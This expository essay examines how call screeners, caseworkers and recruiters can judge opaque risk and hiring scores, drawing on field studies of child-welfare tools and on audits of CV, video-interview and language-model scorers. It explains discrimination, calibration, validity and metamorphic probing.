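# Whether frontline users can evaluate an opaque scoring system

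## What a scoring system is, and what makes one technically sound

A scoring system, statistical or otherwise, turns information about a case into a number or band to guide a decision. Hospitals use them to identify patients at risk, lenders to rank applicants, employers to sort CVs, and child-welfare agencies to choose which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The frontline user sees the score and acts on individual cases, but neither built nor bought the system. Often that person has had no training in how the score is produced and has no document to consult.

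Suppose a teacher calls a child-welfare hotline about a pupil. The call screener has a few minutes to decide whether the agency should investigate, and the screen shows only "17 out of 20". To judge how much weight to give the score, the screener would need to know what it measures, which facts went into it, whether those facts are correct, and how often families who score 17 later come to harm. The screener may override the score by deciding against its recommendation, but has no better grounds for overriding it than for following it.

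### How a score comes about

Developers build scoring systems in a fairly standard way. They collect old cases, including what the agency knew at the time and what happened afterwards. They pick an outcome to predict and fit a formula that links the inputs to that outcome. Then they run the formula on new cases to get a probability for each, and usually group the probabilities into bands.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a tool of this kind that child-protection workers in a Colorado county used during a randomised trial. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 child-referrals (one child on one report) to predict whether the child would enter foster care within two years. It uses several hundred inputs, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. The caller's current allegation is not an input. The formula is a LASSO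 regression, a weighted sum that drops inputs that add little. A sister tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), has produced risk scores from 1 to 20 at a Pennsylvania hotline since 2016. The same method kept 126 of its 451 candidate variables, according to Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

Banding reduces a predicted probability to a coarse rank. Each AFST band holds five percent of child-referrals, so a 17 means that the child's predicted risk is higher than that of roughly four in five others. The probability itself can be much lower than the score might lead a user to think. In the Colorado tool, a score of 1 stood for a chance of removal under 0.5 percent, a 15 for 14 percent and a 20 for 48 percent. A 17 there lies somewhere between 14 and 48 percent, so a user who read "17 out of 20" as 85 percent would greatly overestimate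 the risk. The Colorado display showed the probability in a corner, but the workers appear to have discussed only the 1 to 20 number.

Both tools also highlight the highest score among the children on a report. AFST scores above 17 cover 15 percent of child-referrals by design, but about 24 percent of whole referrals met the county's high-risk rule, which starts above 17. This is presumably because a family with three children has three chances at a high score. Other scores combine several predictions. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes a housing score that bins and sums the results of three models, one each for jail stays, psychiatric hospital stays and frequent emergency-room visits, and converts the total to a band from 1 to 10. Two people who both score 8 may therefore face quite different risks.

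Some newer systems ask a language model to score each case instead of using a purpose-built formula. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the discharge summaries of cancer patients, asked about death within 90 days, and used the probability the model assigned to the answer meaning death as the risk score. Recruiters may already use similar systems. Privacy International's July 2026 investigation, *Humanless Resources?*, notes that the recruitment platform Talenteria advertises its use of ChatGPT for initial candidate screening. The wording of the question is in effect part of the formula in such a system, and the person who reads the score may never see that wording.

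### Where the opacity comes from

Users of an opaque system can see only its inputs and outputs. A semi-transparent system also shows some of the factors, weights or reasons. In 2016 Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the complexity of machine learning at scale. Each source needs its own remedy, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) keeps when it extends Burrell's scheme to the oversight of AI.

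Disclosure removes opacity that comes from secrecy. In Colorado, the full list of candidate inputs is public, but an agreement between the designers and the county keeps secret which of them the fitted formula uses. Publishing the list of inputs used would end that secrecy. If users lack the skill to understand what is disclosed, they need training. Allegheny County offers the AFST's weights on request, but a screener who doesn't know what a regression coefficient is would get little from them without an explanation.

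Neither remedy works well against complexity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who could in principle understand a machine may be unable to in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through. The developer of the language model in the cancer study has released its roughly eight billion weights, but an engineer who downloads them still cannot read off why one patient scored higher than another. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the process by which a neural network learns is opaque, as well as the finished prediction function. By contrast, a weighted sum of 126 variables may be secret or unfamiliar, but a patient person with the list could work through it by hand.

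### Six questions about soundness

A formula that everyone can read may still be a bad one. Technical soundness breaks down into six questions, and a system can do well on some and fail others.

One question is whether the input data are correct for the case at hand. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that Allegheny call workers have access to hundreds of administrative data elements per referral, far more than anyone can check during a call. Some errors can't be detected from the score. An AFST variable is set to zero when the underlying record is missing, so a parent whose jail record failed to link can look the same on that variable as a parent with no jail history. The developers added separate markers for missing data in many categories, which improve the formula but don't help a user who sees only the total score.

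A scoring system is repeatable if it gives the same score each time it is run on the same inputs. A fixed weighted sum is always repeatable, but other systems may not be. Privacy International sent identical CVs to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms and got differing scores on both. A probe is a deliberate run like this, using a repeated, altered or invented case.

Probes also provide evidence about whether a score responds sensibly to its inputs, which means changing in the right direction when a relevant fact changes and staying the same when an irrelevant one does. Privacy International found that generic CVs written by ChatGPT from the language of the job advertisement, without the names of employers or universities, scored higher than human-written ones. The higher scores probably did not reflect merit.

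Discrimination and calibration both compare scores with what later happened. Discrimination is how well the scores rank cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. Calibration is whether the outcome occurs as often as the scores imply. People often confuse the two, but an invented example shows how much they can differ. Two systems, A and B, each gave a percentage risk to the same twenty cases, four of which had the outcome.

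| Cases | Outcome occurred? | Risk according to A | Risk according to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | yes | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | yes | 90% | 10% |
| 5–11 | no | 70% | 30% |
| 12–20 | no | 60% | 10% |

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in many medical papers). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would get 0.5. Here there are 4 × 16 = 64 such pairs. System A orders all 64 correctly, so its AUC is 1.0. System B orders 27 correctly, ties on 30 and gets 7 backwards, so its AUC is (27 + 15) / 64, or about 0.66.

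To check calibration, one takes all the cases with the same score and compares the predicted risk with the share that had the outcome. B's predictions matched exactly, since three of the ten cases it scored at 30 percent had the outcome, as did one of the ten it scored at 10 percent. A gave seven cases a 70 percent risk, which implies about five outcomes, and none occurred. Across the whole table, A's percentages imply about fourteen outcomes, but only four happened. A is the better choice for someone who only needs to know whom to see first, but someone deciding whether the danger is great enough to justify a visit would get a false alarm from A in sixteen of the twenty cases.

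A good AUC shows only that a system ranks cases well. The AFST's AUC of about 0.76 means that if we pair a child whom a court later removed from home with one who was not removed, the removed child had the higher score in roughly 76 of 100 pairs. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), on risk assessment in criminal justice, stresses that AUC does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate.

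Some real systems are like A. With the original wording of the question, the language model in the cancer study had an average AUC of 0.83, but it gave 69 percent of patients a risk of death above 50 percent when only 16 percent died. When Zhan and colleagues changed only the wording, the share fell to 36 percent. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 31 datasets and often found risks that were consistently too high or too low, even where the ranking was good. Both studies used models smaller or older than today's best, so the size of the error may be different in current models. Even so, a language model's percentages should be compared with outcomes before anyone relies on them.

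That comparison needs outcome feedback, which means someone has to learn, case by case or in total, whether the scores turned out right. The feedback is often one-sided. A lender, for example, never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when the decision made about a case determines whether its outcome is recorded. Developers face the same problem as users. The AFST's developers had 82,211 child-referrals available and built the model on the 45,801 that the county had chosen to investigate.

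The sixth question is validity, or whether the outcome the score predicts is the one the decision should depend on. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more broadly, to include accuracy, but its leading example fits the narrow sense. Developers who want to predict reoffending often train models on re-arrests. Arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that different groups commit about equally often, so a model that predicts arrests accurately can still be quite inaccurate about crime.

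Child-welfare scores have the same gap, and official descriptions can hide it. Allegheny County's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described it more exactly as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. Because removal is an action by courts and agencies, Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a model trained on it may be predicting the system's response instead of the underlying danger. They checked against hospital records and found that the odds of an injury visit were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after others. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for other children (1.89). These results give decent support for using removal as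 a stand-in for harm, but also some reason to distinguish between them.

Grimon and Mills also point out that the tool predicts risk, but a screener has to decide which families an investigation would help. Another visit would not always help a high-risk family.

### Predicting, explaining and judging a score

Anyone who works with a scoring system for long forms a mental model of it, which is a belief about how it turns inputs into scores. Users can draw on this model to predict a score before they see it, explain which factors produced it, or judge whether it is right for a particular case. The same model can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another.

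A worker in the Colorado county might notice that families with thick files get high scores, and use that to predict scores fairly well without knowing which of several hundred inputs matter. With the full list of weights, the same worker could explain every point of a score of 17. The worker would still not know whether this child is in danger tonight, partly because the formula doesn't take the call into account.

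In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish understanding what a model will output, and why, from understanding when it is wrong. They argue that explanations typically derive from the model alone, so they can help a user understand its output but cannot show where that output differs from the truth unless the user has some knowledge of the task.

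Showing people how a model works can make them better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 lay participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula. Those who saw a simple two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. The model overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added \$350,000 per bathroom. Participants who could see that figure corrected the mistake less than those who could not. In a later experiment, a note pointing out unusual layouts nearly eliminated this difference, which suggests that the detail of the formula had drawn attention away from the apartment.

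We therefore need to examine how far frontline users can answer each of the six questions using what they can see and try, starting with untrained users.

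## What untrained users work out for themselves

The fullest field study of this question took place at the hotline that uses the AFST. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours there over two visits, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They sat with screeners through 32 calls, seven of which ended in a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners had held their jobs for at least five years, and the tool itself was nearly five years old.

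Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool worked, and one screener asked the interviewer to explain it. Several remembered some training, years before, in how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall anyone telling them which facts the formula used or how much each one counted. Their screen showed only a number, or a message that the referral called for investigation or could be closed. The county publishes documentation for outsiders but deliberately told its own staff little, because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

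The original training had covered more than the workers remembered. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-hour session before the launch on what risk modelling is, how the developers had built the model and how well it predicted. Much of the session was about the policy for using the model. Trainers also told staff that the score did not take the current allegations into account, which was true in 2016 but later changed.

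### How the screeners taught themselves

After reading a family's history and starting a report, screeners made a game of betting on the score before they ran the tool. This is a sensible way to test their understanding of the tool, because a wrong guess exposes a gap in it. Kawakami and colleagues report that the guesses were often accurate, though they give no count, and that surprises were still common. One screener had noticed that a long family history did not always bring a high score. Another said that screeners constantly assumed some single factor had to be driving the score.

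As with the thick files in Colorado, a screener can guess well without knowing which inputs matter, because families with many past referrals also tend to have had more services and to include more adults with records of their own.

Workers also discussed odd scores with each other. Officially, one screener and one supervisor handle each referral, but the office was open-plan and they could all hear each other. A supervisor described the group trying to work out why a referral had scored 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. These conversations let workers learn from others' cases, though a mistaken theory could presumably spread the same way.

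Some workers went further and tested how much a relative's records contributed to the score. They would leave the relative off the referral, run the tool, then add the relative and run it again. Since everything else stayed the same, the difference between the two scores was the effect of adding that person. The comparison could not separate the effects of, for example, a father's age, his months in jail, his past referrals and the presence of an extra parent on the report. Workers could not run much finer tests because the AFST reads the saved referral, and most other changes would have made the official record less accurate or less complete.

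Even a crude test could show users that a firm belief about the score was wrong. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score. When the screener added new allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse to an existing case with an earlier truancy allegation and reran it, the score went up.

Other reruns left people more confused. A supervisor who ran the tool several times saw the score change seemingly at random, once from 14 to 7, with no apparent change in the inputs. A score of 14 puts a child above about 65 percent of child-referrals, and a 7 above about 30 percent. Since the AFST is a fixed weighted sum, either an input had changed where the supervisor could not see it, or the software was at fault. Both are plausible, because the tool draws on several linked databases, some of its variables count events in the past 90 or 180 days and so can change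 overnight, and it had run on some faulty inputs in 2016 and 2017.

Kawakami and colleagues do not give a cause. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that the system keeps a history of every run, including more than 800 variables for each person, so the county may have been able to find the cause by comparing the two runs line by line. The supervisor had only the two totals, and could tell from them that something was wrong or hidden, but not what it was. Experiences like this led some workers to regard the tool as hypersensitive or unreliable.

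Workers could also use a text field to send comments to the people who maintained the tool, but they rarely got an answer they found useful. Some said the replies only explained why the score was right, and a few had given up sending comments.

### Their beliefs beside the published model

Kawakami and colleagues compared workers' beliefs about the formula with its developers' documentation. The table lists the main beliefs and how each could affect a decision.

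| What workers believed | What the model did | Possible effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| More past referrals raise the score | Correct | Helps a worker discount a score that feuding parents have pushed up, but gives no idea how far to discount it |
| A younger alleged victim raises the score | Largely correct | Little harm, unless the worker makes a further allowance for age and so counts it twice |
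| More people on the report raise the score | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims; the number of other children had a negative weight | A worker may dismiss a high score as a product of family size when the other children had lowered it |
| Welfare records raise the score | Out of date: the model stopped using them after November 2018 | A worker may dismiss a poor family's high score as a penalty for claiming benefits when the cause lies elsewhere |
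| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong: the 2018 revision added broad categories of allegation | A worker may count the allegation twice, or fill in that field without realising that it affects the score |

The belief about family size was probably less wrong than the table suggests. The screen shows only the highest score on the referral, so larger families may still have had higher displayed scores even if the formula subtracted something for each of the other children in the home. In that case, the workers noticed a real pattern in the displayed scores but drew the wrong conclusion about the formula.

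We also can't be sure which formula the comparison used. The counts of other children aged 3 to 18 that Kawakami and colleagues describe match the variables in Version 1 of the AFST, which the county retired in November 2018. The only such variables in the list Vaithianathan and colleagues published for Version 2 are a marker for exactly three other children and one for other children under a year old. Allegheny County (2024) dates the full implementation of the LASSO formula to 27 October 2019, and the workers in the study had been using the AFST for nearly five years when the researchers visited, so they were very probably using the later version. The published lists don't include the weights, so we can't tell from them whether other children still lowered the score at that time. If people with the documentation can confuse the two versions, a call screener without it is unlikely to be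 able to distinguish them.

Two of the workers' mistaken beliefs had been true of Version 1, which used records of food assistance and cash welfare and, as the trainers had said, ignored the current allegation. Someone who learned the tool thoroughly in 2017 would have been wrong on both points two years later. The county gave Version 2 a new display to signal that the model had changed, but evidently not everyone learned what had changed. Workers who suspected that poverty still counted were partly right, because Version 2 includes the local poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth.

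Most of these beliefs concern only the direction of an effect. Kawakami and colleagues say it remains unclear how well workers judged the size of any factor's influence, and size matters a good deal. The developers of Version 1 tested a simple rule that flagged every referral involving someone who had been the subject of at least two referrals in the past year. The rule flagged 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of the children on them entered care within two years. For the same number of referrals taken from the top of the model's ranking, the figure was 27 percent. A screener who reads every high score as "lots of past referrals" therefore loses much of the information in the score.

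Workers used these beliefs to decide when to override a score. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the records of a father. The workers knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode the score. Their specific reason for disagreeing combined a belief about the inputs with a fact about the family. The same reasoning fails when the belief is false. A supervisor who blames a high score on welfare records that the formula no longer uses has an explanation that sounds just as specific but is wrong.

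We can't infer the workers' beliefs directly from their decisions, though. Several felt pressure not to override too often, because an analytics team reviewed overrides at monthly meetings. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from closing a referral to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was not high enough to trigger the county's rule.

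### What caseworkers said to each other in Colorado

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The county was testing a new tool in a randomised trial, separate from Grimon and Mills's. Small teams met to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and only randomly chosen teams could see the score. The county filmed 52 meetings and properly saved 41 of the recordings, which covered 207 referrals. Teams with access were to discuss the case first, look at the score, and then make a final decision.

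Each caseworker had received three hours of mandatory training, which did not cover the tool's technical details. Usually one person in the room could explain what the scores meant. Others admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the tool used.

These teams also played the guessing game, and one exchange shows how little users might learn from a wrong guess. A caseworker guessed 8 for a referral and learned that the score was 15. The caseworker asked whether the family had much history, heard that it was not too bad, and decided to stick with 8. The caseworker treated the guess as the better answer instead of looking for whatever had raised the score.

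How a team treated a score depended on whether it matched their own decision. When a low score followed a decision not to investigate, or a high score followed a decision to investigate, they noted the match and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues did not see anyone question a score that matched the team's view. A tool could be wrong as often in these cases as in others, and the team would not have noticed.

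Workers ignored scores in the middle of the range. One team, unsure about a complicated referral, looked up the score, an 8, and did not find it helpful. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The Allegheny workers also generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14. This is understandable, since a team has to decide whether to investigate, and a 12 does not obviously favour either choice. But an 8 meant a low risk, despite being near the middle of the range. In the Douglas County tool, every score below 9 stood for a chance of removal under 5 percent, while a 20 stood for 35 percent. Those percentages were on the same screen as the score. The teams could have agreed on a level of risk that justified a visit and compared each score with it, but the researchers never saw them do so.

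When a score contradicted them, workers usually explained it away. They offered three kinds of reason:

- The tool relied too much on history, so a family with many old reports got a high score however mild the new one was, and a family with no record got a low score even if a child had just been hurt.
- It gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking.
- It lacked context, such as how far to trust the person reporting, or whether the family was already getting help.

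Some of this was well founded. The tool did use historical records and did not use the current report, so a new injury could not affect the score. In other cases, workers explained the score with facts the tool did not have. They could see parents' court records and assumed that the tool used them too. One caseworker thought a family had scored low because its only history was a single drink-driving charge. The Douglas County formula used no parental criminal records, so the assumption was false in Colorado, and nothing on the screen there would have corrected it. The same assumption would have served a screener well in Pittsburgh, where the AFST does use jail records.

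Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team that had been about to close a report of physical abuse looked again at unexplained lacerations after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team that saw a score of 20 alerted the colleagues already handling an open referral on the same child.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more decisions to investigate, and found no significant association (a logistic regression coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04). They take this as confirmation that the scores rarely made workers reconsider, but that alone would not explain the result. If the workers and the tool had both been identifying the same endangered children, high scores and investigations would have gone together even if the workers had never seen the scores. Perhaps there was no association because the workers were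 judging the new report, which the tool did not use. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval implies that a ten-point rise could multiply the odds of an investigation by anything from about 0.4 to 1.8, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible.

### When workers enter the inputs themselves

In Wisconsin, by contrast, the workers studied supplied the inputs. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) draws on eight months at an agency serving about 900 families, where the researchers attended 55 meetings and studied four tools in daily use. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years in the same child-welfare system, with 80 meetings observed and 20 interviews.

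One of the tools, CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), starts from a form with 104 items about a foster child. A caseworker fills it in from what the foster parents report. A formula then recommends mental-health services and a level of foster home, and sets the rate the state pays the foster parents. The caseworkers were certified to complete the form, but had no training in what to do when they disagreed with the formula's recommendations.

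Caseworkers learned to steer the scoring system. They knew that recording greater needs brought a higher payment, and experienced staff showed newcomers how to raise the answers without attracting attention. Some did it to keep a good foster home from giving up a child, some because they thought the basic rate was too low, and some because foster parents pressed them. Others were correcting for a gap in the form, which covers only the previous 30 days. One consultant described a child who became severely unwell every holiday season. Staff edited the answers beforehand because the form had no place for an expected crisis.

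Unlike the Allegheny screeners, these workers could predict and control their tool. They could see every input, change any of them and watch the result, and they had years of practice. They learned how to get a particular output, but that didn't tell them whether the output was right for the child. Their adjustments also damaged the evidence needed to find that out. Saxena and Guha conclude that the data no longer reflected the children's true needs.

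Each staff member mostly knew about the faults that affected their own job, and grew more distrustful of the tool as they kept running into them. For example, a clinical therapist pointed out that children often behave worse when therapy begins to work, so a worsening score can be a good sign. The caseworkers who filled in the form were unaware of this concern.

### Beliefs without a measure of accuracy

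The field studies come from very few places. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed 13 people in one office. The Douglas County recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, and the workers knew that researchers would study them. The county has since changed both the tool and its meetings. The Wisconsin researchers chose to interview experienced staff, although most case managers leave the job within two years. We should not use any of these studies to estimate how common a given mistake is among frontline users in general.

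They are good evidence of what users do when nobody explains a score to them, and they show that a false belief can survive years of use. They don't establish how accurate users' beliefs were overall, or whether the scores that workers rejected were wrong. The guessing games could have supplied part of the answer if someone had written down each guess before the run and compared it with the score. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 20, a person who always guessed 10 would miss by five points on average, so a screener who typically missed by four would have learned very little about the tool.

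## Testing whether the score is stable and responds sensibly

A screener who guesses 12 and then sees 17 knows that the guess missed, but not whether 17 is right. Software testers face the same problem when nobody knows a program's correct output in advance. Elaine Weyuker described it in 1982 in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. Testers call anything that can decide whether an output is correct, such as a table of known answers, an "oracle". A risk score has no oracle on the day it appears, because the outcome may be two years away. Even then, if a family that scored 17 came to no harm, that would not prove the score wrong, because a 17 never meant that harm was certain.

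Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, avoids this problem. The tester runs the program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be, rather than whether any one output is right. For example, someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 37 degrees but may still know that it equals the sine of 143 degrees. If the program returns different values for the two, at least one is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

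For a scoring system, the relations come from the user's knowledge of the work. The same application should get the same score each time. A borrower's score should not depend on whether the form arrived as a PDF or a Word file, and an extra missed payment should not make the borrower look safer. A loan officer can check each of these without knowing the right score.

### Preparing the probes

Users should test the score on invented cases, or on copies of real ones in a test environment, and never falsify a live record. A false entry could trigger a real decision about a family or applicant. It could also affect later scores, because many systems store the data entered.

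*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer a job applicant's personality from a CV or LinkedIn profile. Once Humantic AI had received an email address and a LinkedIn link in the same document, it gave the same personality scores to any later document with that address, even an otherwise blank page. When the researchers submitted a CV containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", the scores for the connected LinkedIn profile changed. They used their own accounts, but the same experiment with an applicant's account could have altered that applicant's scores.

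An invented person is safer to test with but has no history in the linked databases, so the test covers only the part of the formula that uses facts entered by hand. A user without a test environment may be limited to testing invented people and rerunning real cases unchanged, where the employer allows it.

For each run, the user should log the date and time, every input, the score, and the version number if the screen shows one. Writing down the expected result beforehand also helps. The Colorado caseworkers readily found reasons to dismiss a score that surprised them, and a written prediction makes that harder. Each probe should change only one thing so the user can tell what moved the score.

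### Repeating identical runs

The first test is to score the same case repeatedly with nothing changed. Suppose a recruiter submits one CV 30 times and gets the same score every time. The score might still vary occasionally. If each run has a probability p of giving a different score, the chance of 30 identical scores is (1 − p)³⁰. When p is 5 percent, that chance is 21 percent, so a system that gives a different score once in twenty runs would pass fairly often. When p is 10 percent, the chance is only 4 percent. The highest p that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of passing is 9.5 percent.

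Statisticians shorten this calculation to the rule of three, which says that after n runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 30 such runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, and after 300, about 1 percent.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble ordinary use. Thirty runs in five minutes can't reveal a change that happens overnight. A system that stores its first score and repeats it would also pass, even if the underlying formula is erratic. Thirty runs of one CV provide evidence only about that CV, so a recruiter who wants to know how often scores vary in general would do better to run 30 different CVs twice each.

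Crystal gave identical scores when Rhea and colleagues resubmitted the same CVs, both immediately and a month later. Humantic AI's scores changed for a few people even in back-to-back runs, though the changes were tiny. The researchers suggest that Humantic AI's formula either has a random element or updates itself with every case it scores. The second possibility would be more worrying for an employer, because an applicant's score could then depend on who had applied earlier.

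When a system asks a language model for a score, the same CV might get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, because the model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of probabilities. Developers can turn this randomness down to zero, but small rounding differences in how the provider's computers process requests may still change an answer. Other systems, like the one in the cancer study, read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. This avoids the random draw and should make the score much steadier. The person reading the score usually can't tell which design the developer chose.

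Privacy International found that products now on sale can give different results for identical CVs, although this alone doesn't show that randomness is the cause. The research on essay marking is mixed. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which formal analysis found language models' ratings reliable across thousands of essays, but also studies that found bias and failures under adversarial testing. Even a good result over thousands of essays doesn't rule out an occasional large jump in the score of a single essay.

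Users therefore need to measure the variation in their own system. If ten runs of one CV produce scores from 68 to 75, a three-point gap between two candidates is no reason to prefer either. If the variation is random, averaging several runs reduces it by the square root of the number of runs, so the average of four runs varies half as much as a single run.

### Changing what should not matter

The next probe changes something irrelevant to the decision, such as file format or spelling. Rhea and colleagues did this with material from 94 graduate students, most of whom supplied both a CV and a LinkedIn profile. They scored two versions of each person's material and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if both versions put the applicants in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Following a standard text on psychological testing, they treated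 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as desirable. Both products score several personality traits, so the table gives the lowest and highest correlation for each comparison.

| Versions compared | Product | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CV as PDF and as Word file | Humantic AI | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| CV as PDF and as plain text | Crystal | 0.822 to 0.918 |
| CV without and with a LinkedIn link | Humantic AI | 0.077 to 0.688 |
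| CV and LinkedIn profile | Crystal | 0.233 to 0.526 |

A CV and a LinkedIn profile contain different facts, so some disagreement in the last row is reasonable. But the vendors treat the two sources as interchangeable, and an employer could rank one applicant's CV against another's profile.

Crystal's median score for each trait hardly differed between PDF and plain text, but some individual scores changed a lot. Two people's "steadiness" scores rose from around 30 in plain text to around 60 in PDF, and two others' fell by about as much. A user should look at how far individual scores move as well as at the average, because the average can hide these changes.

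The timing weakens some of these comparisons. Crystal scored the PDFs four months before the plain-text versions, and a similar gap separated the Humantic AI runs with and without the link. Rhea and colleagues discount the delay for Crystal because its scores had not changed over one month. They are probably right, but the company could have updated the product during the other three months. The researchers could have avoided this doubt by running both versions on the same day, as they did for Crystal's CVs and LinkedIn profiles.

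In 2021, journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, applied the same idea to video interviews. They tested software from Retorio, a Munich start-up, that infers personality from an applicant's recorded answers. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) explains that they produced several hundred clips and changed one factor at a time. In some, an actress gave the same answers in the same style but wore different outfits. For others, producers edited recordings of a varied group of people. The edited recordings are the cleaner test, because nobody can give exactly the same performance twice.

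According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, an actress scored lower on conscientiousness when she wore glasses. Another applicant scored much higher on conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism with a bookshelf or art in the background than with a plain wall.

Retorio replied that these factors also count in a normal job interview. The company was disputing the assumption that glasses and backgrounds are irrelevant, not the measurements. Any metamorphic test depends on an assumption like this. Most recruiters would presumably agree with the journalists that a bookshelf is irrelevant, but a user would do well to agree with the employer on what is irrelevant before running the test, because otherwise the supplier can excuse any failure afterwards.

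Some newer systems are much less sensitive to surface features. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer that their own company built on OpenAI's GPT-5 series of models. The scorer marks students' short written answers about interpersonal dilemmas from 1 to 5 and is meant to ignore writing quality. They randomly replaced, deleted or inserted characters in 545 answers and scored them again. The average score stayed within 0.13 points of the original 3.11 with up to 30 percent of characters affected, a level at which text is barely legible. At 50 percent, it fell to 1.70.

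These results are also averages, so they would not have changed if half the answers had gained a point and the other half had lost one. Walsh and Ivan used more than 500 answers to measure small average effects, with a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations. With 20 answers, the margin would be about ±0.44 standard deviations, or half a point on the five-point scale. A frontline user is therefore unlikely to detect a small average bias. A large jump in a single case is much easier to establish if repeat runs of that case give similar scores.

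### Changing what should matter

The user now changes a relevant fact and predicts which way the score will move. The Bavarian journalists tried something similar with four commercial services that rate how sexually suggestive an image is. Two of the services gave a low rating to a bare-chested male reporter. When he put on a black bra, which covered more of his body, both rated him as very suggestive. Bayerischer Rundfunk attributes this to training examples that led the software to rate any picture of a person in a bra as very suggestive. The journalists could run this test without knowing the correct rating for either image, but they had to assume that covering more skin should not raise the rating. Someone could object that lingerie is suggestive on anyone.

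Users can easily be wrong about which way an input will move the score. Version 1 of the AFST gave a negative weight to other children in the home. A screener who expected them to raise the score would have recorded a failure, even though that weight might have made the predictions more accurate. An unexpected direction is a reason to ask the developers why, and they may have a good answer.

A score that doesn't change is also hard to interpret, because banding can hide a change in the underlying probability. In the Colorado tool, the bands from 15 to 20 are about seven percentage points apart on average, so a new fact could raise a child's predicted risk by several percentage points without changing the displayed score. The user can make the test more sensitive by making a larger change, such as adding five missed payments to a loan application instead of one.

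### Trying a nonsensical case

A user who submits a nonsensical case knows roughly what the result should be, because the system should either refuse to score it or give it a very low score. The journalist Hilke Schellmann tried this on two interview products in 2021. MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* reports that she first took a phone interview with Curious Thing's software in the normal way and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then took it again, answering every question by reading aloud from a German Wikipedia article, and scored 6. She also scored 6 on another attempt.

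We can tell that the 6 is wrong only because we know that the answers contained no English. Repeating the test would not have exposed the error, since the score was the same both times. Checking whether the score moved in the right direction would also have missed it, since the score did fall when she stopped speaking English.

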